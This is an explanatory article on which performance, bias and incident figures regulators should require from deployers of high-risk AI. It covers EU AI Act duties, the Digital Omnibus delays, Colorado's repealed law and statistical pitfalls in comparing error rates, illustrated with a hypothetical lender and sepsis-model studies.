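# What regulators should require companies that deploy high-risk AI to report: performance, security and bias metrics

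## Who deploys high-risk AI and what they must already report

Reporting rules for high-risk AI require organisations that use AI for serious decisions to tell a public authority how the system is working. A bank may use such a system to decide who gets a loan, an employer to sort job applications, a hospital to read scans, or a taxi company to drive its cars. The authority may need to know how often the system errs, whether it treats some groups of people worse than others, how well it withstands attack, and what happened when it failed. Regulators of aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices have collected similar information for decades, but the rules for AI in general are new and limited. The European Union AI Act's reporting duties for users of high-risk systems will not apply before December 2027. Colorado, the first US state to pass a comprehensive AI law, repealed it in May 2026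 before it took effect.

### Deployers, providers and high-risk systems

The AI Act divides responsibility between providers and deployers. A *provider* develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and then sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A *deployer* uses an AI system in its own work. Both definitions cover companies and public bodies (*Article 3*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). One organisation can be both, such as a bank that commissions its own scoring model and runs it under its own name.

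A *high-risk AI system* is one that a law singles out because its errors can seriously affect health, safety, rights or access to essential services. Under the AI Act, a system can qualify through either of two annexes. Annex III lists uses, including hiring, education, law enforcement and credit, and lawyers often call the systems on it "stand-alone". Annex I lists product laws and covers AI that works as a safety component of a product such as a toy or a medical device. Point 5(b) of Annex III covers systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score, but excludes systems that detect financial fraud (artificialintelligenceact.eu). The European Commission has drafted guidelines on these categories. According to *Essential Services Spotlight*, a note on the draft by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, evaluating creditworthiness means assessing a person's ability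 and willingness to meet an obligation to pay.

A hypothetical lender in an EU country receives 40,000 applications for consumer loans each quarter. It scores every application with a model bought from a software company, then approves 24,000 (60%) and refuses 16,000. The lender is the deployer, the software company is the provider, and the model is a high-risk system. If the lender also runs a second model used only to detect forged payslips, that model falls under the fraud exception, even though an applicant it wrongly flags may also be refused a loan.

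### Periodic reports and incident reports

A *periodic report* is a set of figures that a company sends to a regulator at fixed intervals, whether or not anything went wrong. An *incident report* is a notice about a particular harmful or dangerous event. The lender's numbers show why a regulator who has only one of the two will miss problems.

Suppose the lender's approval rate falls from 60% to 52% over a year. In the last quarter it approves 20,800 applications, 3,200 fewer than before. The applicants may have changed, or the model may have stopped working well on them. Nobody at the lender would think to file an incident report, because nobody could say which day the trouble started, but four consecutive quarterly figures would clearly show the decline.

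Now suppose the approval rate is otherwise steady, but a faulty data feed makes the model refuse 200 qualified applicants in one afternoon. The quarter's approvals drop from 24,000 to 23,800 and the rate from 60% to 59.5%, a change any regulator would take for noise. The regulator would learn of the fault, its cause and the names of the people whose applications should be reconsidered only from a report on the incident itself.

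### What Article 26 requires of deployers

Most of a deployer's duties under the AI Act are in *Article 26*, which the European Commission reproduces in full in its online edition of the Act. The lender must follow the provider's instructions for using the model, assign competent people to oversee it, and monitor its operation "on the basis of the instructions for use". That phrase limits the monitoring duty a good deal, because the provider writes the instructions. They might require the lender to watch for applications with missing data but include nothing about refusals among older applicants. The monitoring duty would then give the lender no clear reason to count those refusals.

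The lender must also keep the model's automatically generated logs, where the lender controls them, for at least six months unless other law sets a different period. Six months of logs would cover about 80,000 of its applications. That is enough to reconstruct a recent fault but not to check whether the scores were right, since many borrowers who default do so a year or more after they take the loan. Lenders regulated under EU financial-services law keep the logs with the records that law already requires, which may be kept for longer.

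A deployer must contact the authorities in two situations. The first is when it has reason to think that the system, used according to the instructions, may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must then suspend its use of the system and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority (the national body that enforces EU product rules) without undue delay. The second is when it identifies a serious incident, which under the Act means a failure that leads to death, serious harm, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of fundamental-rights law. It must immediately inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Article 73 sets the deadlines for the provider's own report, and the article applies to the deployer if it cannot reach the provider.

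The lender handles about 440 applications a day. Once it concludes that it has "reason to consider" the model risky, it must stop using the model and find some other way to decide on them. This duty to suspend protects applicants, but it also discourages warnings, because a lender with doubts has a motive to avoid reaching that conclusion. A rule that let deployers report a suspicion first and settle the question of suspension with the regulator afterwards would probably bring in more warnings, but it would leave some bad systems running for longer.

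Under the AI Act, deployers such as banks that must meet internal-governance requirements in EU financial-services law fulfil their monitoring duty by complying with those requirements. The Act therefore adds no monitoring to what a bank's existing supervisor demands. The clause refers only to monitoring, so the natural reading is that a bank's duties to give warnings still apply.

Article 26 requires only one periodic report. Deployers of "post-remote" biometric identification systems, which identify people after the fact, for instance by running face recognition on recorded footage, must report their use of these systems every year to the market surveillance authority and the data protection authority. The reports may combine several deployments, and they exclude sensitive operational data related to law enforcement. The European Commission page lists no figures that a report must contain.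 A police force could presumably satisfy the wording by reporting how many searches it ran and omitting the number of false matches, which matters more to the people the system picks out.

The article's remaining disclosures go to people other than regulators. An employer must tell its workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace. The lender must tell its 40,000 applicants a quarter that it is using the model on them. Deployers must also cooperate with authorities that take action over a system, so a regulator who already suspects something can ask for more.

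### The fundamental-rights assessment

Before they start using a high-risk system, some deployers in the EU must assess how their use may affect fundamental rights and notify the market surveillance authority of the results, on a template that the EU's AI Office is to draw up (European Commission, *Article 27*). The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and anyone who deploys AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. *Recital 96*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, gives banks and insurers as examples. The duty does not cover an ordinary private company that screens job applicants with AI, although hiring is a high-risk use.

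Our lender is on it. Before the model scores its first applicant, the lender must describe:

- the process in which it will use the model
- how long and how often it will use it
- the kinds of people whom the model is likely to affect
- the specific harms that they risk
- the arrangements for human oversight
- what the lender will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain.

The lender can complete the assessment before it has made a single decision, and none of the six items requires an error rate or an approval rate. The duty applies to the first use. If something in the assessment later changes, the lender must update it, but the text does not explicitly require it to notify the authority again. An authority that receives the assessment learns which lenders use scoring models and what harms they were concerned about at the start, which helps it decide whom to inspect. Two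 years later, it still cannot tell from the assessment whether those harms have occurred.

### Who measures performance

Providers must measure how a high-risk AI system performs after it goes on sale. According to the European Commission's *Article 72* page, they must run a post-market monitoring system that "actively and systematically" collects and analyses performance data throughout the AI system's life, so that they can judge whether it still meets the Act's requirements. Their technical documentation must include a written plan for this monitoring.

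Deployers hold most of the data on which this depends. In the lender's case, the software company knows what score its model gives to a set of inputs, but the lender has the repayment records. Without those records, the software company cannot tell whether about 5% of the applicants its model rated at a 5% risk of default did default. Article 72 refers to data "which may be provided by deployers", and Article 26 requires deployers to inform providers "where relevant". Neither article specifies what the lender must hand over or how often. The software company will have to secure the data by contract, and a large bank may well refuse.

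Article 72 also does not require the provider to send the results to anyone. The plan is part of the documentation that authorities can inspect, but the provider keeps the measurements. So in an ordinary year, with no serious incident or suspected risk, our lender makes 160,000 decisions and refuses 64,000 people, and neither it nor its supplier sends the market surveillance authority any figures under the Act.

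This arrangement has some merit, particularly for faults inside the model, because it puts the work where the expertise is. One software company may serve fifty lenders, and it can compare them and repair the model for all of them at once, while fifty sets of quarterly figures could overwhelm an authority with a small staff. But many failures depend on where the model is used. The lender chooses the score below which it refuses people, decides when its staff may overrule the model, and draws its own mix of applicants. Two lenders with the same model can get quite different results, and the provider's average across its customers would hide the difference. The authority can still ask for data, but it first has to know that there may be a problem.

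### What the Digital Omnibus changed

Articles 26 and 27 do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act and postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline, and it sets two dates for the obligations on high-risk systems:

| Kind of system | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
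| Stand-alone systems in Annex III, such as credit scoring and hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Many web pages still give August 2026 as the date for stand-alone systems. The new dates also appear in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. Legislators said they changed the dates because the technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. According to the law firm Cooley, companies would otherwise have had to demonstrate compliance without finished benchmarks.

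Article 72, which covers provider monitoring, is in Chapter IX of the Act, and the postponement covers only parts of Chapter III. Provider monitoring has therefore formally applied since the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. In practice it has little effect, because the postponed parts include both the rules that classify a system as high-risk and the requirements against which a provider would measure its system.

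The Omnibus also changed the rules for the monitoring plan. The original Act empowered the Commission to adopt a harmonised template for the plan by a binding act. The amended Article 72 instead requires the Commission to publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first deadline. The European Union explains in the preamble that this will give providers flexibility to tailor monitoring to their own organisation. A binding common template could have led providers of similar systems to measure similar things, although it would not have sent regulators any figures. With a voluntary one, a provider of credit models may track default rates by score band while its competitor tracks customer complaints, and an authority that inspects both will struggle to tell which model works better.

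The Omnibus barely changed the deployers' own duties. Article 26 is unchanged, and the amended Act requires the Commission to write guidelines on how to apply it. Those guidelines could specify which figures a deployer should monitor, but could not oblige anyone to report them. Article 27 became a little easier to satisfy. A deployer that has already carried out a data protection impact assessment, which EU privacy law often requires, may now refer to it or include the relevant parts. The deployer must still notify the authority. Another amendment allows deployers to process sensitive personal data when strictly necessary to detect bias, but does not require them to look for bias.

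The amended Article 111 may matter more than the new dates. It applies the Act to high-risk systems that were already on the market before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The preamble dates a system from when the first unit of its type and model went on the market. Suppose the software company first sells its credit model in the EU in March 2027, and our lender installs a copy in 2029. As long as the design stays the same, the lender's copy counts as an old system, and neither Article 26 nor Article 27 binds the lender. This exemption has no end date for private deployers, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), another law firm's summary, describes the test as whether someone has "substantially modified" the system. Lenders retrain their models as the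 economy shifts, so how long they stay exempt will depend largely on whether retraining counts. Until that is clear, a regulator cannot assume that every deployer of a high-risk system will owe it warnings in 2028.

### Colorado's repealed duty to notify

Colorado's 2024 law, SB 24-205, took a more direct approach. It applied to high-risk systems that played a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. A deployer whose system had caused algorithmic discrimination would have had to notify the state's attorney general. In the terms used above, this was an incident report, but an unusual one because the incident was a pattern of unfair outcomes. Finding such a pattern requires comparing decisions across groups. The law therefore required deployers to run a risk management programme and carry out annual impact assessments. Without that work, few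 deployers would have found any discrimination to report.

Colorado's AI Act was due to take effect in February 2026, but the state postponed it. On 14 May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, which repealed the act and replaced it with a narrower law. The new law drops the duty of care, the risk assessments and the notices to the attorney general, according to *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

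Polis signed the 2024 law with reservations about its "complex compliance regime". Levi and Ghaemmaghami report in *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* that industry critics called the requirements unworkable and argued that they would stifle innovation and burden smaller companies most. The Trump administration objected to the law's aim as well as its cost, arguing that state rules against algorithmic discrimination endanger American competitiveness and force developers to take race and sex into account. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law, and the federal government moved to join the case, the first time it had done so against a state AI law.

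By contrast, *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by the US privacy group EPIC, calls the deleted provisions important safety and testing requirements. EPIC also points out that the new law exempts many of the industries most likely to use automated decisions, and that people cannot sue under it when a company violates their rights.

The complaint about cost is partly fair, but it applies more to the testing than to the notice. A letter to the attorney general costs a company very little, while comparing outcomes across groups every year takes staff and data that a small firm may lack. A legislature could have exempted small deployers or prescribed one simple test, and kept the notice for everyone else. The constitutional complaint is harder to resolve by redesigning the law. According to EPIC, xAI argued that provisions of the law violated the First Amendment's protection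 of free speech and the guarantee of equal protection. That kind of argument threatens any American rule that requires companies to measure and report bias, but a rule about error rates or security seems much less exposed to it. Because the repeal removed many of the disputed provisions, the courts may never rule on the argument.

The remaining requirements will apply from 1 January 2027 if the attorney general finishes the necessary rules and xAI's suit does not delay them. Deployers must tell people that they use automated technology in consequential decisions. When a decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain the decision and the technology's part in it. The person may then correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider the decision, to the extent commercially reasonable. Deployers must keep records for three years, including which version of the system they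 used. Levi and Ghaemmaghami note that only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, and must usually give the company 60 days to fix the violation first.

If our lender did the same business in Colorado, it would owe an explanation to each of the 16,000 people it refuses in a quarter, and to borrowers it approves on terms so much worse than similar customers get that they can barely afford the loan. Creditors who already send refusal notices under federal law can adapt those. Each letter may help the person who gets it, but an applicant who reads that the model gave weight to a short credit history has no way to learn that it refused people of her age or background twice as often as others. The attorney general, who could find that out, receives neither the letters nor any totals. The three years of records would let an investigator calculate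 the rates later, if something else had prompted an investigation.

### Duties that bind deployers now

A few duties do apply in December 2026. In the EU, deployers must take measures to support AI literacy among the staff who operate their systems. The Omnibus softened this duty in July, and deployers don't have to file anything to meet it. Colorado's general privacy law already covers companies that profile people to decide whether to grant them services such as insurance, housing or employment. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, such a company must publish a notice that describes the logic of the profiling and states whether anyone has evaluated the system for accuracy, fairness or bias. Consumers can also opt out of some kinds of profiling. New York City goes further for hiring tools and requires employers to publish the results of a bias audit.

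A separate Colorado law also governs how insurers use algorithms and external consumer data. SB 26-189 leaves that law in place and generally treats insurers subject to it as meeting SB 26-189's own requirements. The legislature thus withdrew the general duty to report discrimination but kept the rules for insurers, under a regulator that already knew the companies.

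## What makes reported figures comparable

A regulator that orders lenders to report an "error rate" may receive figures that are not comparable. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026), a catalogue of safety tests for AI models, documents the same problem there. Tests that share a metric name such as "accuracy" or "safety score" often differ in what they count, who judges the results and how they add them up. How much this matters depends on how the regulator wants to use the figures.

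### The purpose decides the metric

A faulty data feed made our lender's model refuse 200 qualified applicants in one afternoon. The lender normally refuses about 176 people a day, so the fault more than doubled that day's refusals, but it barely showed in the quarterly figures. A regulator that wants to spot defects should therefore ask for daily counts, or for an alert when a day's refusals double. Lenders don't need to define a refusal the same way for this purpose, because the regulator compares each lender only with its own recent figures.

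To track one deployer over several years, a regulator needs a definition that stays the same from quarter to quarter, even if no other deployer uses it. To rank deployers, the regulator also needs them to use the same definition and denominator, have similar applicants, and put similar effort into finding mistakes. Figures published to inform the public have to meet nearly the same standard as a ranking, because people who see two lenders' error rates side by side will rank the lenders anyway.

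*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often compare systems using figures that were collected for monitoring or compliance and cannot support the comparison. Its main example is automated driving, where official counts of crashes and human takeovers look like a safety ranking of companies. It describes five mismatches between a figure and the claim based on it: construct, exposure, domain, capture and governance. The paper contains no measurements of its own. The evidence comes from hospital research, much of it about a single model from the medical-records company Epic that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

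### Construct, exposure and domain

A construct mismatch occurs when a figure measures something other than what the company says it measures. A lender might report the share of refusals it reversed after a complaint as its error rate, but that share also depends on how easy it is to complain. Facebook had the same problem with post removals. In 2019 a group of independent experts told the company that reversals on appeal "should not stand in as the sole public metric of accuracy", according to the DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*.

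Even a medical diagnosis can be defined in more than one way. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested Epic's model on 198,494 hospital visits against three established definitions of sepsis. They measured its performance by AUROC, which is the chance that a random patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a random patient without it (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

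| Definition | Main use | Sepsis cases | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | US hospital quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public-health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

A hospital that could pick its own definition could raise its score from 0.85 to 0.94 without touching the model.

An exposure mismatch is a difference in the denominators used to calculate rates. *Exposure* is the number of opportunities for an event to occur, and there is often more than one reasonable way to count it. Suppose our lender finds that it wrongly refused 120 people in a quarter. That is 0.3% of its 40,000 applications, or 0.75% of its 16,000 refusals. A competitor with as many applications refuses only 4,000 people and finds 60 wrongful refusals, which is 0.15% of applications but 1.5% of refusals. The competitor's rate is half our lender's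 by one measure and double by the other. The rate per application measures an applicant's risk of being wrongly refused, while the rate per refusal measures how likely a refusal is to be wrong.

The choice can matter even more when a system makes repeated predictions about the same person. Epic's model scores each patient every 15 minutes. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it in two ways on 31,951 hospital stays. Judging each stay by its highest relevant score gave an AUROC of 0.86 and 6 false alerts for every true one. Judging the model every hour gave an AUROC of 0.62 and 24 false alerts for every true one. The hourly method is closer to what a nurse experiences. Tuttle and colleagues consider the per-stay method biased towards optimism, partly because it ignores false alerts that a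 patient set off long before sepsis began. They acknowledge that the hourly results depend on how far ahead the model has to predict.

A domain mismatch arises when two deployers use a system on different people or in different conditions. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed Epic's model at four US health systems, each of which had tuned it to its own patients. They set the alert threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, the AUROC was 0.92 and 20% of alerts were correct. At Oregon Health & Science University, the AUROC was lower (0.85), but 26% of alerts were correct because sepsis was about three times as common there, which made each alert more likely to be right.

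The share of a lending model's flags that are correct depends partly on how many applicants would default. Suppose two lenders use the same model, which flags 60% of future defaulters and 10% of everyone else, and each has 1,000 applicants. If 3% of the first lender's applicants would default, the model flags 18 defaulters and 97 good borrowers, so 16% of its flags are right. If 10% of the second lender's applicants would default, it flags 60 defaulters and 90 good borrowers, so 40% of its flags are right. A regulator that compared only these two percentages would conclude that the second lender has a better model, when it only has riskier applicants.

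### Deployers that look harder find more errors

Deployers discover only some of their errors, and some deployers look harder than others, which creates a capture mismatch. Two lenders might each wrongly refuse 500 people in a quarter. If one waits for complaints and learns of 25 cases, while the other rechecks a random tenth of its refusals and finds 50, the more careful lender will report twice as many errors.

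US hospitals report how many surgical patients develop blood clots. *Evaluation of surveillance bias and the validity of the venous thromboembolism quality measure* (Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues, 2013) found that hospitals that scanned more for clots had higher clot rates. In Medicare claims for 954,926 discharges from 2,786 hospitals, the quarter of hospitals that scanned least had 5.0 clots per 1,000 patients after adjustment for risk, and the quarter that scanned most had 13.5. Part of the gap could arise because doctors scan more when their patients are at higher risk, and no adjustment removes that completely. But hospitals with more accreditations and other signs of quality had worse clot rates even though they gave preventive treatment slightly more often, which is hard to explain unless they were also looking harder for clots.

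Voluntary reports by staff have a similar weakness. Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015), in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, found no significant association between English hospitals' reporting rates and their death rates. Hospitals reported more incidents where staff said management encouraged reporting, and fewer where it punished the people involved, though both correlations were weak. Howell and colleagues also cite an earlier review of case notes, which found that the national system picked up only about 5% of errors that harmed patients. They advise against using reporting rates to judge a hospital's safety.

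The best remedy is probably to make all companies check for errors to the same extent. A regulator could require every lender to recheck a random sample of refusals and report the results separately from complaints. If a lender refuses 16,000 people, rechecks 1,600 of them and finds 50 wrongful refusals, it can estimate that it wrongly refused about 500 people in total, with a plausible range of roughly 370 to 650. This works for errors that a reviewer can recognise from the file, such as wrong income data, but it cannot show whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

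Where sampling is too expensive, the regulator can at least ask how each deployer finds its errors and how many cases it checks. It should also not penalise a high count by itself, since a lender can lower its count by searching less. Howell and colleagues suggest tightly defining a few incidents so that staff know exactly what to report. Numbers may still rise in the first years of a new rule. *Beyond the operating room*, a review of infections after bowel surgery, describes how better case-finding artificially raises infection rates, an effect that tends to fade.

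### Governance and the evaluation contract

The remaining mismatch is in governance, or who controls the evidence. Epic advised hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour of a visit if the patient had no blood-count result yet, because those scores varied a lot in its own tests. Wong and colleagues followed this advice, so they left out patients who developed sepsis within that hour without a blood count. This removed between 9.8% and 30.1% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. Epic may have had a sound technical reason, but a supplier should not be able to decide which of its model's failures are counted without disclosing that decision.

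Lin and colleagues point out that the organisation with the best access to the data is often the least independent. They do not want to exclude that organisation, because outsiders frequently lack the logs and denominators that a serious evaluation needs. They recommend openness about methods, outside audits and independent replication.

Their broader proposal is an *evaluation contract*, a written specification of the assumptions that connect a figure to a claim. It starts with the claim and works back to the evidence. Suppose the regulator wants to know whether our lender wrongly refuses fewer than 1% of applicants who meet its lending criteria. The contract would have to define a wrongful refusal (construct), give the number of applicants who met the criteria (exposure), state which loans and customers the claim covers (domain), describe how the lender finds its mistakes (capture), and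 specify who may see the files and who chose the 1% benchmark (governance).

Lin and colleagues want evaluators to settle these points before deployment, because missing data may be impossible to recover later. A lender that deletes its logs after six months, the AI Act's usual minimum retention period, cannot count last year's eligible applicants. The contract is still a concept, and Lin and colleagues say more research is needed on how well it carries over from vehicles to other uses.

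### How much a small count can prove

Two deployers can agree on all five points and still lack enough data for a comparison. Suppose deployer A, a large bank, reports 12 serious errors in 400,000 decisions, and deployer B, our lender, reports 4 in the 40,000 decisions it made in one quarter. Both define a serious error as a decision that relied on another person's records. A's rate is 3 per 100,000 and B's is 10, so B looks more than three times as bad.

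The number of rare errors depends partly on chance, so a lender may have two in one quarter and six in the next without any change to its system. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of underlying rates that fit the count reasonably well. At the lower end, a count this high or higher would occur only 2.5% of the time, and at the upper end, a count this low or lower would be equally unlikely. The interval is about 1.6 to 5.2 per 100,000 for A and about 2.7 to 25.6 for B. An underlying rate of 4 would fit both, so ranking A and B on these figures would be unreliable.

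The two rates may still differ even though their intervals overlap. B makes one in eleven of the combined decisions, so if the underlying rates were equal, it would make about 1.5 of the 16 errors on average, and four or more about 5% of the time. That gives an inspector good reason to call B, but it is weak evidence for telling the public that B is the worse lender. If both rates held for a full year, the intervals would narrow to about 2.2 to 4.0 for A and 5.7 to 16.2 for B, and the regulator could be much more confident that B's rate is higher.

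Now suppose B reports no serious errors. If the underlying rate is *p*, the chance of making *n* decisions without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n* (the rule of three). With 40,000 decisions, B's rate could still be as high as 7.5 per 100,000, well above the 3 per 100,000 that A reported. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking of any report of zero events how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long.

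Rankings that neglect this uncertainty can be unreliable, as hospital rankings show. *Reproducibility of Hospital Rankings Based on Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services Hospital Compare Measures* reports that 70% of hospitals moved to a different tenth of the ranking between two overlapping periods, and that 34% moved even when the ranking had only three groups. Real changes in care are unlikely to explain so much movement. *The most dangerous hospital or the most dangerous equation?* explains that small hospitals tend to land at both the top and the bottom of such tables by chance, and small lenders would too. Printing a confidence interval beside each rate helps, but *Statistical analysis of arthroplasty data* notes that the interval does not directly measure how uncertain a rank is, and that measuring this requires a computer simulation.

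### The fields that every periodic report needs

Most of these problems become visible if each report opens with the same eight fields. Our lender might fill them in like this:

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| System and version | Credit model 4.2, with a new cut-off score from 10 March |
| Use | Approving or refusing consumer loans; staff may overrule the model |
| Population | All adult applicants, online and in branches |
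| Number of decisions | 40,000 (24,000 approvals and 16,000 refusals) |
| Counting rule | Decisions that relied on another person's records, at most one per application |
| How errors were found | Automatic identity check on every decision, plus complaints |
| Share of cases with known outcomes | Repayment known for 95% of loans granted a year earlier, and for no refused applicants |
| Uncertainty | 4 errors, or 10 per 100,000 (95% interval 2.7 to 25.6) |

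The version field has to include the deployer's own changes, because a new cut-off can alter the results as much as a new model. The share of known outcomes matters because a default rate that covers 95% of loans deserves more trust than one that covers half. A deployer that finds no errors should still fill in every field. *Towards standardized measurement of adverse events in spine surgery* gives the reason: "No report does not equal no occurrence."

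### Whether uses differ too much to compare

Critics can object that high-risk uses have too little in common for any shared metric. A missed case of sepsis and a wrongly refused loan, for example, do not belong on one scale. Methods for monitoring AI after deployment are also still immature. The US standards agency NIST held three workshops on such monitoring and recorded repeated calls for more guidance on methods (NIST, 2026). A rule requiring every deployer to report the same error rate would mostly produce figures that nobody could interpret.

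No single metric suits every use of high-risk AI, but a regulator can give every deployer the same eight fields and set different metrics for each use, so that it compares consumer lenders only with other consumer lenders. The EU has tried something similar with online platforms under its Digital Services Act. According to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reporting rules under the Digital Services Act now in effect* (2025), inconsistent reports had made it hard to compare how platforms moderate content, and a compulsory template has applied since July 2025. The Commission has since said that people can easily compare the volume of decisions across platforms in areas such as scams. But a common template does not ensure that platforms report the right figures. The DSA Observatory complains that the reports still lack precision (the share of removals that were correct) and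 recall (the share of harmful posts that the platform caught).

It is harder to decide how narrowly to define a use. Mortgages and payday loans are both credit, but their applicants differ so much that a single table for both would be misleading. If the regulator splits the category too finely, each group will contain only a handful of lenders, with very wide intervals. At first, the regulator can avoid much of this difficulty by comparing each deployer with its own past, because the use stays the same and most of the population usually does too. When a lender replaces its model or changes its counting rule, it should report both the old and the new figures for at least one quarter. Otherwise the regulator cannot tell whether the system improved or the lender only started counting differently.

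## Which performance metrics to require

Accuracy, the share of a system's predictions that are correct, means very little when the outcome is rare. In Wong and colleagues' study of Epic's updated sepsis model, 3.3% of 227,091 hospital visits involved sepsis. A model that never raised an alert would have missed every case and still been right about 96.7% of the visits.

### Error rates from a table of counts

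Our lender approved 24,000 loans in one quarter, and 1,296 of the borrowers (5.4%) defaulted within a year. Suppose its model had flagged 2,400 of these loans as high-risk, and the lender made them anyway but for smaller amounts. A year later, the results look like this:

| | Defaulted | Repaid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 480 | 1,920 | 2,400 |
| Not flagged | 816 | 20,784 | 21,600 |
| Total | 1,296 | 22,704 | 24,000 |

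The model was right about 21,264 loans, which gives an accuracy of 88.6%. If it had flagged nobody, its accuracy would have been 94.6%, so a regulator that ranked models by accuracy would prefer one that does nothing. The same table gives three more useful figures:

- The *false-positive rate* is the share of people without the outcome whom the system flags. The model flagged 1,920 of the 22,704 borrowers who repaid, or 8.5%.
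- The *false-negative rate* is the share of people with the outcome whom the system misses. The model missed 816 of the 1,296 defaulters, or 63%. Medical studies usually report *sensitivity*, which is the share that the system catches (here 37%).
- *Precision* is the share of flags that are right. Of the 2,400 flagged borrowers, 480 defaulted, or 20%.

False positives matter most when a flagged person loses a loan or a job interview, and false negatives when a missed case is dangerous, as with sepsis. Precision matters to staff who have to respond to every alert, because they will start to ignore a system that is usually wrong. But precision depends on how common the outcome is, so it is a poor basis for comparing deployers.

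A regulator should always ask for the false-positive and false-negative rates together, along with the threshold at which the system raises a flag, because a deployer can improve either rate at the expense of the other by moving the threshold. If our lender flagged everyone, it would miss no defaulters but wrongly flag every good borrower. AUROC summarises performance over all possible thresholds, so it does not show which one the deployer uses. *Transforming sepsis management*, a review of AI for sepsis, recommends reporting sensitivity and precision at thresholds that clinicians would use in practice.

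### Calibration

The model also gave each borrower a probability of default. These probabilities added up to 960 predicted defaults among the 24,000 loans, but 1,296 occurred, a ratio of actual to predicted defaults of 1.35. *Calibration* is the agreement between the risk a model predicts and how often the outcome occurs. A ratio of 1 would mean that the two agree overall. Calibration matters whenever someone uses the probability itself, for example to set an interest rate or decide how much money to hold against losses.

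An extra 336 defaults would be too many to attribute to chance if borrowers defaulted independently, because the count would then rarely be more than about 60 away from 960. But a recession or a factory closure affects many borrowers at once, so their defaults are not independent. The ratio shows that the predictions were too low, but not whether the model was badly built or the economy got worse.

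A single ratio can also hide where the errors are. Suppose the model predicted 240 defaults among the flagged loans and 480 occurred, while it predicted 720 among the rest and 816 occurred. The ratio is 2.0 for the flagged loans and 1.13 for the others, so the model underestimates risk most for the riskiest borrowers. In another quarter, overestimates in one group could cancel out underestimates in another and produce a perfect ratio of 1. Lenders should therefore report predicted and actual defaults for each band of scores.

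AUROC doesn't measure any of this, because it depends only on how the model ranks people. If the model halved every borrower's predicted risk, its AUROC would stay the same. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) evaluates a model of borrower default every year and combines AUROC with expected calibration error and the Brier score. Expected calibration error is the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a default, 0 for a repayment). The study also measures how much ranking and calibration change from one year to the next. A regulator could use that too, since a lender will find it hard to set prices with a model whose calibration swings every year, even if its average calibration looks good.

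### People the system turned down

All the figures so far cover only people who got a loan. The lender refused another 16,000 applicants and cannot observe whether they would have repaid, a problem known as *selective labels*. The false-positive rate of 8.5% covers only good borrowers who were flagged and still got a loan, so it does not measure how often the lender refused good applicants, the error that matters most to applicants.

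The most direct remedy is to approve a small random sample of the applicants the model would refuse. Suppose the lender approves 2% of them, or 320 people, and 48 default. The default rate among refused applicants is then about 15%, with a plausible range of 11% to 19%. Most would have repaid, but they are nearly three times as likely to default as the lender's other customers, so refusing them may still be reasonable. The regulator learns more by comparing this rate with the model's predictions. If the model predicted an average default risk of 25% for these people, it overestimates the risk of refused applicants.

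Random approvals cost the lender money, and a default also harms the borrower. Responsible-lending rules may prohibit some of these loans. The lender could limit the experiment to applicants just below its cut-off score, but then it would learn nothing about those with lower scores. Medicine has a similar dilemma. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* discusses withholding a model's output for randomly chosen patients to measure its performance, and warns that this may put those patients at risk once the tool is part of standard care.

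The lender could instead ask a credit bureau what happened to refused applicants who borrowed elsewhere. This is cheap and exposes nobody to extra risk. Suppose 6,000 of them got a similar loan from a competitor and 540 (9%) defaulted. These people probably looked safer than the others, since another lender approved them. If the true default rate for all 16,000 refused applicants is 15%, the rate for the other 10,000 would be 18.6%, more than twice the 9% in the bureau data. The competitor's loans may also have been smaller or had different interest rates.

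The quickest option is to have experts recheck a sample of refusals, but the experts can also only predict whether an applicant would have repaid. They should not see the model's score, because they may tend to agree with it.

A sensible rule might require a quarterly review from every lender, an annual comparison with bureau data where a bureau exists, and random approvals only from the largest lenders. Employers have no equivalent of a credit bureau, so a regulator of hiring tools would have to rely more on review and on employers' interviews with small random samples of rejected candidates.

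### Predictions that change the outcome

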